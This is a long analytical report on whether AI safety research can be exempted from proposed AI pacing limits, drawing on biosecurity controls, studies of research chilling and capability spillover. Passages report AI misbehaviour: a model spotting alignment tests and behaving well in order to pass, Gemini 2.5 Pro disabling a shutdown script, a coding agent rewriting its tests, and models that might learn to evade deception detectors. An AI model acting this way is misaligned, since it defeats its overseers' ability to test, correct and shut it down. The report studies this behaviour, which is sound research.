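In biology, officials have had to separate protective work from dangerous work even when a single experiment is both. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. A virologist might make a bird flu virus spread more easily between ferrets to learn which mutations to watch for in wild birds. The experiment also produces a virus that could start a pandemic if it escaped.

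In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It also asked researchers who already had funding for such projects to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still test natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses stronger.

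Under the exemption, the head of the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Researchers therefore had to persuade the agency that their work was urgent as well as useful.

MERS researchers had a strong case for an exception. Ordinary mice do not catch the disease, so the researchers were adapting the virus to mice to test vaccines and drugs. That made it more harmful in a mammal and brought the work under the pause. The NIH let several of these projects resume in December 2014, about two months after the pause began. The pause stopped 21 projects in total. The NIH granted exceptions to 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, before the pause ended in December 2017.

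Two months is quick compared with the Wassenaar negotiations, and the exceptions show that a purpose test can let useful work go ahead. But the NIH could consider each case individually because there were only 21, and a large AI company may run that many experiments in a morning.

The scope of the pause caused a longer dispute. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, whether the pause covered its coronavirus experiments. EcoHealth argued that it did not, because the experiments used bat viruses that nobody had shown to infect people. The NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that one engineered virus had made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth said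 it had reported the result in 2018. Politicians and scientists still disagree whether the work was gain-of-function research.

### Vaccines, and the order of 2025

The policy that replaced the pause in December 2017 required extra review before the government funded work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It exempted two named activities, surveillance (such as collecting and sequencing viruses) and vaccine development and production. A vaccine maker that bred a fast-growing flu strain could tell at once that the review did not apply.

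In 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended removing both exemptions. They reasoned that an enhanced virus is equally dangerous whether or not it was made for vaccine research. This is a serious argument against exempting work by its purpose in any field where the experiment itself can cause harm. It applies less to reporting software flaws, because telling a manufacturer about a flaw creates little new danger.

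President Trump took a stricter approach in May 2025. Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to write one. The order covers research on disease-causing agents and toxins if the research could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment or changing which species it infects. Research can therefore fall under the order because of a result the scientists did not intend.

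The order does not exempt vaccine work. Agency heads can make exceptions but must report them to the science office for review. The NIH first told scientists to identify any of their own projects that met the definition. In July it ordered dozens of projects to stop, including some on tuberculosis.

The tuberculosis cases show how much depends on the vague test of whether work could have significant consequences for society. Researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises and which drugs might overcome it. Producing resistance is one of the seven outcomes, so the decision depends on that test. One official may think of a resistant strain escaping into a city, and another of a routine experiment that laboratories have done safely for decades. The 120 days ended in early September 2025 without a new policy.

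### Features that made an exemption usable

Exemptions were easiest to use when they named an activity. People could classify their own work as "vulnerability disclosure" or "vaccine production" with reasonable confidence, but they had to guess whether an official or a judge would consider it "good faith" or "urgently necessary". However, a list of activities leaves out some useful work, like the unpublished explanation sent to Shanghai, and may include some dangerous work. An AI law could name activities such as testing a new model for deception, or reporting a dangerous behaviour to the team responsible for correcting it.

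Exemptions also worked better when researchers did not need permission in advance. HP left the Tokyo contest because it could not get licences quickly enough for the work, and Congress's exemption for security testing let the system's owner, who might not want to learn of its flaws, veto the test. The 2021 export rule lets people act without prior approval and answer questions afterwards. That is reasonable when a mistake does limited harm, but the case for requiring permission first is much stronger for work on a virus that could start a pandemic.

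None of these rules gave researchers an independent appeal with a short deadline, so the evidence for a fast appeal comes mostly from what happened without one. Researchers had to wait for the next Wassenaar meeting, the next copyright proceeding or an agency to act at its discretion. The quickest relief came when the NIH released the MERS projects after about two months. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, so a safety team that waited as long for a ruling could not start work until most or all of that period was over.

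## How much research did these controls deter?

Withdrawn papers and cancelled contests show that controls on knowledge can stop lawful research, but not how often they do. Several groups have tried to measure the loss, nearly all of them at American universities. They found fear, delays, higher costs, some refused contracts, and falls in output of about 1% to 11%. They also found researchers who carried on by changing their topic or wording.

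### Restrictive clauses in university contracts

If a contract clause could make a university lose the fundamental research exclusion, the university has to negotiate the clause away, accept it or refuse the money. Between August 2003 and February 2004, 20 universities reported such clauses in their federally funded awards, including subcontracts from companies. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (April 2004) analyses 138 of these clauses. The same universities did this again in the second half of 2007, and COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) counts 180.

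| Outcome | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| University accepted the clause as written | 40 | 38 |
| Sponsor agreed to different wording | 60 | 84 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| Negotiations continued | 23 | 42 |
| Total | 138 | 180 |

Among the cases that had ended, universities refused the award in 13% the first time and 12% the second. They got the wording changed in more than half. A refusal stopped that university from doing the project, though a company or another university may have done it. Accepting a clause had drawbacks too, and in several cases graduate students could not take part.

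Delay was the more common harm. Of the 74 cases in the first set whose length the universities recorded, 55 lasted more than a month. In 2007 the average was 67 days. One university spent seven months settling the publication terms of a multimillion-dollar subcontract, and then the Defense Department insisted that no foreigners work on it. Such delays could leave students without a project or hold up their theses.

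The rise from 138 to 180 is weak evidence that restrictions were spreading. Limits on publication fell from 105 to 91, and limits on foreign staff from 29 to 26. The growth came from other clauses, such as reminders about export controls, which universities had hardly reported before. COGR and AAU acknowledge that the reporting system had improved and that administrators may have become more alert. Reporting was also uneven, with the University of Maryland contributing 33 of the 180 cases and Texas A&M none. Neither survey counted the awards that came without such clauses, so nobody can calculate what share of research the clauses affected.

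Universities also disagreed about which clauses were acceptable, so the same clause could end a project at one university and cause little trouble at another. In the first survey, two institutions accounted for 16 of the 18 acceptances of the Defense Department's standard clause on releasing information. In 2007, three universities, all with secure facilities, accounted for every acceptance.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

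After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", which are germs and toxins listed as dangerous. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government, and staff need a federal security check. In 2010 Dias and colleagues compared research on two of these agents, anthrax and Ebola, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't listed.

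They did not find a collapse. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports that the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after the rules took effect, and that new scientists and institutions entered the field. But the government had also greatly increased funding, and the number of papers per million dollars fell:

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
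| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

The cost per paper rose almost sixfold for anthrax and more than twofold for Ebola. It also rose by about half for *Klebsiella*, which the new rules did not cover. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost rose by a factor of nearly four for anthrax but only about 1.5 for Ebola.

The figures can't establish that the laws were to blame, despite the headline of The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped design the original rules, has an interest in defending them, but his objections are good. Dias and colleagues did not account for what kind of research the money paid for. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive under any rules, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. A sudden increase in funding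 may also produce fewer papers per dollar while laboratories are still expanding.

The evidence on collaboration is also mixed. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax. The decline in anthrax collaboration came in work that did not require live, virulent bacteria, where the rules on possession should have mattered least. Researchers may have been avoiding the whole subject, or foreign partners may have lost interest for other reasons. Many newcomers to select-agent research did not stay, though Morse suggests some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

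In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had to spend research money on security. Yet in a later survey 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Many of them still worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Surveys of people working in a field probably understate the opposition because they miss those who have already left.

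### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

The best recent data come from two US campaigns that put pressure on scientists without banning any research topic or collaboration with China. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage and led to prosecutions of academics, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. The NIH also began asking universities about scientists who might have hidden foreign funding.

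*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid of conducting research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the 445 scientists who intended to avoid grants, 84% gave fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures as a reason. This is a chilling effect in the strict sense, because these scientists were worried about errors and not about a forbidden activity.

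The percentages are probably too high for the whole population. Respondents volunteered, and the survey was for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to one of the prosecutions. Xie and colleagues warn that both likely biases would exaggerate the harm. Respondents also had other reasons for unease, since 83% had experienced insults outside work in the previous year.

Intentions are also a poor guide to what people do. In the survey, 61% of respondents had thought about leaving the United States, but Xie and colleagues describe the number who had returned to China as very small compared with the number who stayed. Using the addresses on published papers, they estimate that junior scientists were already returning at four to five times the 2005–2010 rate by 2018, and at five to six times that rate in most fields by 2021. The China Initiative did not start this trend,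 though it may have sped it up.

### Output after the investigations

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of American life scientists to find out whether behaviour changed after the investigations began. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 scientists who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not China. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

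The number of biomedical papers by scientists with Chinese collaborators fell by about 2% relative to the other group. Before adjustment, these scientists' average fell from 5.9 papers a year to 5.8, while the other group's stayed at 3.0. When Jia and colleagues included papers outside biomedicine, the relative fall was about 1%. Citations to these scientists' work fell by about 10%, but this is harder to interpret because the papers may have been worse or other scientists may have become reluctant to cite them.

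The fall extended far beyond the people under investigation. By July 2021, universities had disclosed NIH investigations of 214 scientists, a tiny number compared with the 35,140. Scientists at universities with publicly known cases did no worse than those elsewhere. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, and several had become unwilling to start projects with Chinese partners. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, so fear did not cause all of the effects.

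COVID-19 is the main difficulty in attributing the decline to the investigations, because China's strict pandemic policies could have harmed its foreign collaborators more than other scientists. The pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole decline, which began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. But it could still explain part of it, because 2020 and 2021 make up most of the period studied after the investigations began.

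Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, estimate a larger loss by looking at ethnicity instead of past collaboration. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%, and these researchers left at a 10% higher rate. Flynn and colleagues argue that formal policy changes cannot explain the whole pattern and attribute it partly to perceived hostility. These figures come from the abstract of the paper's May 2025 revision. Fortune (2024) reported an estimated loss of "up to 6%" from the first version, and a change this large between drafts suggests the estimate is rough at best.

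### New topics and new words

Some scientists responded by moving to safer subjects. Gang Chen, an MIT engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2021 before dropping the case a year later, switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, looked for such moves across science and engineering. They matched 6,926 American scientists who had often published with colleagues in China to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign colleagues were in other countries. To detect a change of topic, they checked whether a scientist's new papers cited different journals from the old ones.

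From 2019, the scientists with Chinese collaborators changed topic more than the matched group and received 17.5% less federal funding a year. Because Li and colleagues count grants awarded, the drop in funding could reflect fewer applications as well as more rejections. Scientists often changed topic before winning any new grant, which suggests that funding was not the only reason they changed. By the end of 2021, 92% of those with Chinese collaborators were still publishing, compared with 95% of the matched group.

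Scientists who changed topic lost less funding on average. But in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, those who switched lost more, and switching did not clearly protect junior scientists or those of Asian descent. Even where those who switched did better, switching may not have been the cause, since scientists with more options would find it easier both to change topic and to win grants.

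A fall in research on one subject can therefore overstate the loss to science as a whole, because some of the effort moves to other subjects. But the choice of subject still matters. If experts on a dangerous virus switch to harmless ones, the number of papers may hold steady while preparation for an epidemic suffers.

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the controls had little effect. The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3–6 percentage points in fields with military uses, such as computer science, physics and engineering, compared with 8–24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. If research-security policies had scared people away from sensitive work, the fields with military uses should have seen the largest declines. Much of the general decline occurred because Chinese scientists were publishing many more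 papers without foreign partners, which lowers the share even if the number of collaborations doesn't fall.

Wagner makes no causal claim. The data cover China's partners in all countries, so a Chinese computer scientist who replaced an American co-author with a German one would leave the total unchanged. The result is therefore compatible with the losses that Jia, Li and their colleagues found in the United States.

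Wagner also examined the titles and abstracts of computer science papers. Security-sensitive words became less common in papers by authors in China after 2018, while they became more common in the field worldwide. The sample was small and the results are preliminary, but they are consistent with some authors continuing their collaborations and describing them differently.

Such rewording makes it hard to study deterrence by searching for keywords. *Science under Threat?* (2026) addresses this problem in economics, where papers on gender, race and the environment came under political pressure in 2025. Relative to British economists' output, American economists' output fell more on these subjects than on others. This suggests that they did less research on these subjects, rather than only describing it differently, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance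 (p = 0.056). A comparison between American universities with high and low federal funding showed no significant difference between papers on these subjects and other papers.

### Research that nobody began

All these methods miss projects that someone considered and dropped without telling anyone, because those projects leave no contract, grant number or paper. The university associations could count awards that their members refused, but not grant competitions that professors decided not to enter. In the NIH case, joint projects that scientists never started would take years to show up as missing papers, so the estimated losses up to 2021 may be too low.

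Comparing groups does not solve the problem, because the comparison group may change too. If the investigations also frightened scientists who had never worked with China, the gap between the groups understates the harm. The gap can also overstate the harm. If an agency moves a $100,000 grant from a scientist who had worked with China to one who hadn't, the funding gap between the groups grows by $200,000, but science as a whole loses no funding.

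### A limit on a few AI companies

A waiting period for new AI models would probably frighten far fewer people. It would apply to a handful of companies with large legal departments and would not depend on anyone's ethnicity or foreign contacts. An Anthropic engineer who misjudges the company's voluntary 14-day wait does not risk prison or deportation. A wait would also involve little expense comparable to securing hundreds of laboratories, because the companies already control who can use their unreleased models. The percentages from the China studies are therefore weak evidence of how much AI safety research a wait would deter.

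The fear of honest mistakes is more likely to carry over, especially if a law imposed heavy fines. Twenty universities with experienced contract staff could not agree on which clauses were harmless. AI companies could disagree in the same way about an interpretability experiment that requires changes to training code. One company's lawyers might allow it on the first day, while another's might tell the team to wait until the period ended.

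The NIH investigations did unintended harm when they pushed a biologist out of a productive field, but if a waiting period pushed engineers from capabilities research into safety research, many of its supporters would be pleased. Engineers could also just relabel their projects, much as some computer scientists seem to have reworded their abstracts. The number of projects labeled as safety research would rise in either case.

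Regulators could not measure the effect by comparing thousands of scientists, because the rule would cover only a few companies. Published papers would not help much either, since companies keep many results private and a two-week delay would not be noticeable in papers that take months to write. However, companies can record who uses a model and for what, which the university studies could not draw on. Before a model finished training, safety teams could list the experiments they wanted to run on it in the first weeks. An outside evaluator could later check which ones they had run, altered or dropped, and ask why. Researchers might still leave experiments off the list because they assumed the lawyers would refuse.

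## Can safety research be separated from capabilities research?

An exemption for safety research assumes that such research does little to make AI models more capable. Any capability gain it does produce is called capability spillover. The best-known example is the training method behind ChatGPT, which began partly as alignment work.

### Learning from human preferences

After pretraining, a language model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of similar questions, because both occur in its training data. Developers want helpful and honest answers, but nobody can write those goals as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the goals from people's choices. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. Christiano saw it as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems.

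The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. The scores imply a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

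In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. People who compared answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training probably taught the small model few new facts, and InstructGPT models did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests. But they did what people asked, and in these comparisons that mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size.

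### Did human feedback speed up the field?

That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Christiano soon defended the early research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the method did not yet matter much to profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also expected accidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed anything up.

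A critic in the comments replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Others credited ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient chat window.

The two sides disagreed less than it had first seemed. The critic guessed that AI investment in 2023 would total $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted an effect of that size and estimated that very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic thought the harm would be greater, because an unusually large share of the new money would go directly towards building such AI.

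All of these figures are guesses based on thin evidence. One commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT and seemed to have been trained without RLHF, but the claim about its training was someone else's guess. Two successive OpenAI models offered a cleaner comparison. The earlier one learned to imitate its own highest-rated answers, while the later one used a reward model. But OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data.

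Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) says that using it after pretraining has been critical to the success of language models, particularly in programming and mathematics, and the first papers it cites for this use are those from 2017 and 2022. Other researchers would surely have developed RLHF eventually, but that is a weak defence when considering a slowdown, which only changes when things happen. Christiano himself wrote that in most of science, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner.

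### Safety tests that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether common safety tests measure anything other than general ability. The term means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

Researchers computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is its value on this combination. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model that was good at one test tended to be good at the rest.

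Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

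| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
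| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests largely measured capability, and the name of a research area did not reliably show which ones did. For example, calibration is how well a model knows the likelihood that its answers are right. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% among language models, while another, root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards being right, so a better-informed model gets a better score even if it judges its own uncertainty no better.

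The correlations show that a more capable model would usually do better on TruthfulQA anyway, but they do not show that work on truthfulness makes models more capable. Still, if a team's only evidence of progress is a higher TruthfulQA score, an outsider cannot tell whether the team improved the model's honesty or its general knowledge. The negative correlations are more useful for an exemption because they identify problems that ordinary capabilities research was unlikely to fix, such as sycophancy, which got worse as models improved.

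The study used models from 2024 and earlier, some of them tiny by current standards. It left out interpretability because that field had no well-established tests.

A new skill can improve a model's safety score without making the model safer, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing alignment tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, it had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to noticing a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction made the test more accurate without giving the model any new ability.

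### From a circuit to a new architecture

Knowing how a model works can also help someone build a better one. The standard example is the induction head, a mechanism that helps a model continue repeated patterns. If C followed B earlier in a passage, the model can predict C when B appears again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains how two components of a small model do this together. One records which symbol preceded each position, and the other uses that record to find C and predict it again. Induction heads appear suddenly during training, just as the model becomes much better at learning from examples in its prompt.

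Researchers at Anthropic published a detailed study of induction heads in 2022. That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the study to design a new component for language models, called H3 (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). Most language models are transformers, which compare every symbol in a text with the ones before it (a step called attention), so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so they need much less computation to process long texts, but they were worse at language.

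To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models a task based on induction heads, which required recalling the symbol that had earlier followed a marker. Two older state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. Fu and colleagues then designed H3 to store particular symbols and compare them with later ones. H3 scored 100%, as did attention.

The gain carried over to ordinary text. Fu and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next symbols a model is choosing between, so a lower score is better.

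| Design (about 125 million weights) | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | – | 20.6 (attention in all layers) |

Without attention layers, H3 was much better than the older designs, so the circuit research clearly helped. That research contributed less to the headline result, a hybrid that beat the transformer, because adding two attention layers to one of the older designs worked almost as well.

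The H3 paper worried some safety researchers. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant replied that people had often credited interpretability with capability advances, but that none of these advances had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. That claim is harder to defend now, because Mamba, a later design that builds on H3, is part of IBM's 2025 Granite 4.0 models, although these are not among the most capable models.

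Less formal work has also led to better models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits years of research on attention, including models' odd tendency to concentrate much of it on a few positions, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of this research came from ordinary engineering curiosity, so it would be unfair to attribute it all to safety research. But a rule that exempted interpretability as a subject would cover it.

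*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that does interpretability research on other models, using a library of 32 methods. The system has found unrecognised risks in models used in scientific laboratories and has made models more capable in computer science and other fields. A company that ran it on a new model under a safety exemption could both find risks in the model and make it more capable.

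### Training on a model's internal activity

Spillover is more direct when researchers use interpretability to change a model during training. Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions written in the style of a pirate, which gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to see what a model would learn from each example and keep only the wanted part. It expects this approach to produce both better alignment and more efficient learning. The essay does not try to separate the two benefits, though Goodfire sells such work and so has a commercial interest in claiming both.

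Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire tried a version of this on hallucinations, which are false statements that models make confidently. They used probes, small classifiers run on a model's internal activity. One pair of probes found factual claims in the model's answers and flagged those that were probably false. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged claim. Another pair of probes scored its attempts, and reinforcement learning made successful corrections more likely.

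Hallucinations fell by 58% in Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, but only when it ran with the probes. The model's own improvement accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The model's performance on standard tests held steady.

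By that measure there was little spillover, since the model became more reliable without becoming more generally capable. The training method could have wider effects. Scoring a correction with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring it with the original grader, a larger model with web search. Prasad and colleagues hope to use probes in the same way for other tasks whose results are expensive to check, and that expense is an obstacle for capabilities research too.

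Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, defends this line of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He would count preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, "as both safety and capabilities". Fixing the coding agent that rewrote its tests would be an example.

Many safety researchers object to using interpretability in training. They want to keep it as an independent check on finished models, and they fear that a model trained against a deception detector will learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* warns that training on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Goodfire replies that its hallucination probe still worked on the trained model, and suggests using some techniques for training and others for testing.

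Nanda guesses that training on a model's internal activity purely to improve capabilities, such as writing tidier code, would damage checks that rely on that activity much less than training on it to make the model safe. If he is right, an exemption based on purpose would allow the more damaging use while restricting the other.

### Should researchers publish interpretability findings?

The H3 paper made a theoretical worry about publication practical. One participant in the 2023 discussion considered the field harmful overall. The participant argued that anyone can use a finding for alignment or capabilities, and that capabilities will usually benefit more because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. This participant wanted some findings shared only with alignment teams at the leading companies and a trusted group outside them.

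Another participant pointed out that the conclusion does not follow, because the first method that solves an alignment problem is very valuable, while another way to make models more capable may add little if many already exist.

A third participant thought that barriers to publication would harm a young field more than any spillover would. The participant also thought that newcomers in particular should stop worrying, because a first paper rarely has much effect.

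In the United States, a group that withholds a finding because it might speed up AI development, as with the unpublished deception detector, also loses the legal protection of the fundamental research exclusion for that finding.

The participant who considered the field harmful also suggested, as a compromise, that researchers study things that matter mainly for alignment, such as a model's values, instead of trying to understand everything about how models work. One reply was that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody has noticed yet.

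Google DeepMind's team has since moved towards narrower work, though for other reasons. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published on 1 December 2025, said that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chose problems on which it could measure progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into separate features, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the essay, the team said the autoencoders were good for discovering unexpected things but often no better than simpler methods once researchers knew what to look for.

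Some of the team's practical projects have almost no use in capabilities research. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether its task or the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it.

Another project supervised by team members had more obvious uses. The researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the earlier version it was built from. They found that the earlier version could already do much of the reasoning but failed to go back and reconsider at the right moments. Prompting it to reconsider at those moments recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The stated goal was to understand what such training teaches, but a company could also use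 the answer to make the training cheaper.

### Which kinds of work spill over most

The evidence supports a rough ranking of types of safety research, from least to most spillover into capabilities. This ranking is a judgement about typical projects, and nobody has measured spillover across the whole field.

| Kind of work | Typical spillover | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model for deception or dangerous skills | Low | The test leaves the model unchanged |
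| Monitoring a model at work | Low | Its output is a warning about an action |
| Resisting jailbreaks, removing dangerous knowledge | Low | Capability gains do not bring these properties with them |
| Interpretability | Usually low, sometimes large | Findings about how models work can inform new designs |
| Oversight of work that people can't easily check | High | Better grading makes better training possible |
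| Training for reliability | High | The improved model is itself the result |

Even the work at the top of the table can advance capabilities. An automatic test of whether an agent can break into a computer can become a training exercise if someone rewards the agent for passing. Ren and colleagues note that developers implicitly compete on benchmarks. A monitor that catches an agent's mistakes can also supply examples for training the next agent. In these cases, though, someone has to take a further step after the safety work is finished, and an outsider could see that step.

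Oversight research is harder to separate from capabilities research. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, developers need other ways to judge answers, and the same grading methods help them both keep control of the models and continue improving them. Ren and colleagues found that the question sets used to test such methods, including QuALITY and the science test GPQA, were in effect capability tests. Their results show that those tests could not distinguish progress in oversight from gains in capability, not that oversight research is useless for safety.

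Training for reliability includes RLHF and work on hallucinations and reward hacking. Companies want reliable models whether or not they care about safety, so a researcher's intentions are least useful here for predicting the work's effect. Ren and colleagues complain that some papers count as safety research mainly because of who wrote them, and are "one reframing and a new author list away" from ordinary capabilities work.

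### Two positions on spillover

Some people conclude that no useful line separates safety research from capabilities research. They argue that engineers also need to understand and control a model to improve it, so spillover should be expected everywhere. Good intentions do not prevent it, and the largest cases are hard to foresee. Christiano's team could not have known in 2017 that its method would help produce a product that grew faster than any consumer product before it. Expert reviewers might not have foreseen this either, since the NSA approved the grant behind RSA without noticing the threat.

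Others answer that a few famous cases are weak evidence about the average project. Most evaluations, monitors and studies of misbehaviour leave a model no more capable, and people can identify them without asking about anyone's motives. Ren and colleagues, severe critics of much safety research, still found several areas where progress was distinct from capability. They recommend reporting how closely scores on each new safety test correlate with capability. A simpler check for a single project is to run standard capability tests on the same model before and after the change, as Prasad and colleagues did.

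The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the largest spillovers and the other about typical ones. In deciding which activities to exempt, typical spillovers matter more for those at the top of the table, and the largest spillovers matter more for those at the bottom. Before-and-after tests would help with activities in the middle, but they would have missed H3, because the induction-head research did not change the model it studied. The gain appeared later, in a different model built by other people.

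The delay between a safety finding and the capability gain it produces matters for a waiting period of 14 to 90 days. Human feedback took five years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, and the study of induction heads took months to lead to H3. AI help may have shortened such delays, but a finding about a new model's circuits would probably still need time to become a better design. But a fix for reward hacking can improve a coding agent the same week, and the company can then immediately use that agent to help develop its next model.

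## How do the proposals of 2026 draw the line?

Under any limit on capabilities research, someone has to decide whether a mixed project, such as fixing a coding agent so that it stops cheating, may go ahead. Several groups published rules for this in the second half of 2026, but they had no shared definition to start from. On 18 November, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "pacing" AI had become a popular idea in Washington and San Francisco, although "no one knows what that means".

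Most of the drafts deal with compute, the computing power that a company divides among its customers, training runs and experiments. In these drafts, the line determines which work counts towards a compute cap.

### A definition that prefers to restrict too much

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out to define the uses of compute that a law or a voluntary commitment would limit. They want the definition to meet three requirements:

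- If companies spend much less compute on capabilities activities, AI progress must slow substantially.
- This must remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- Reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

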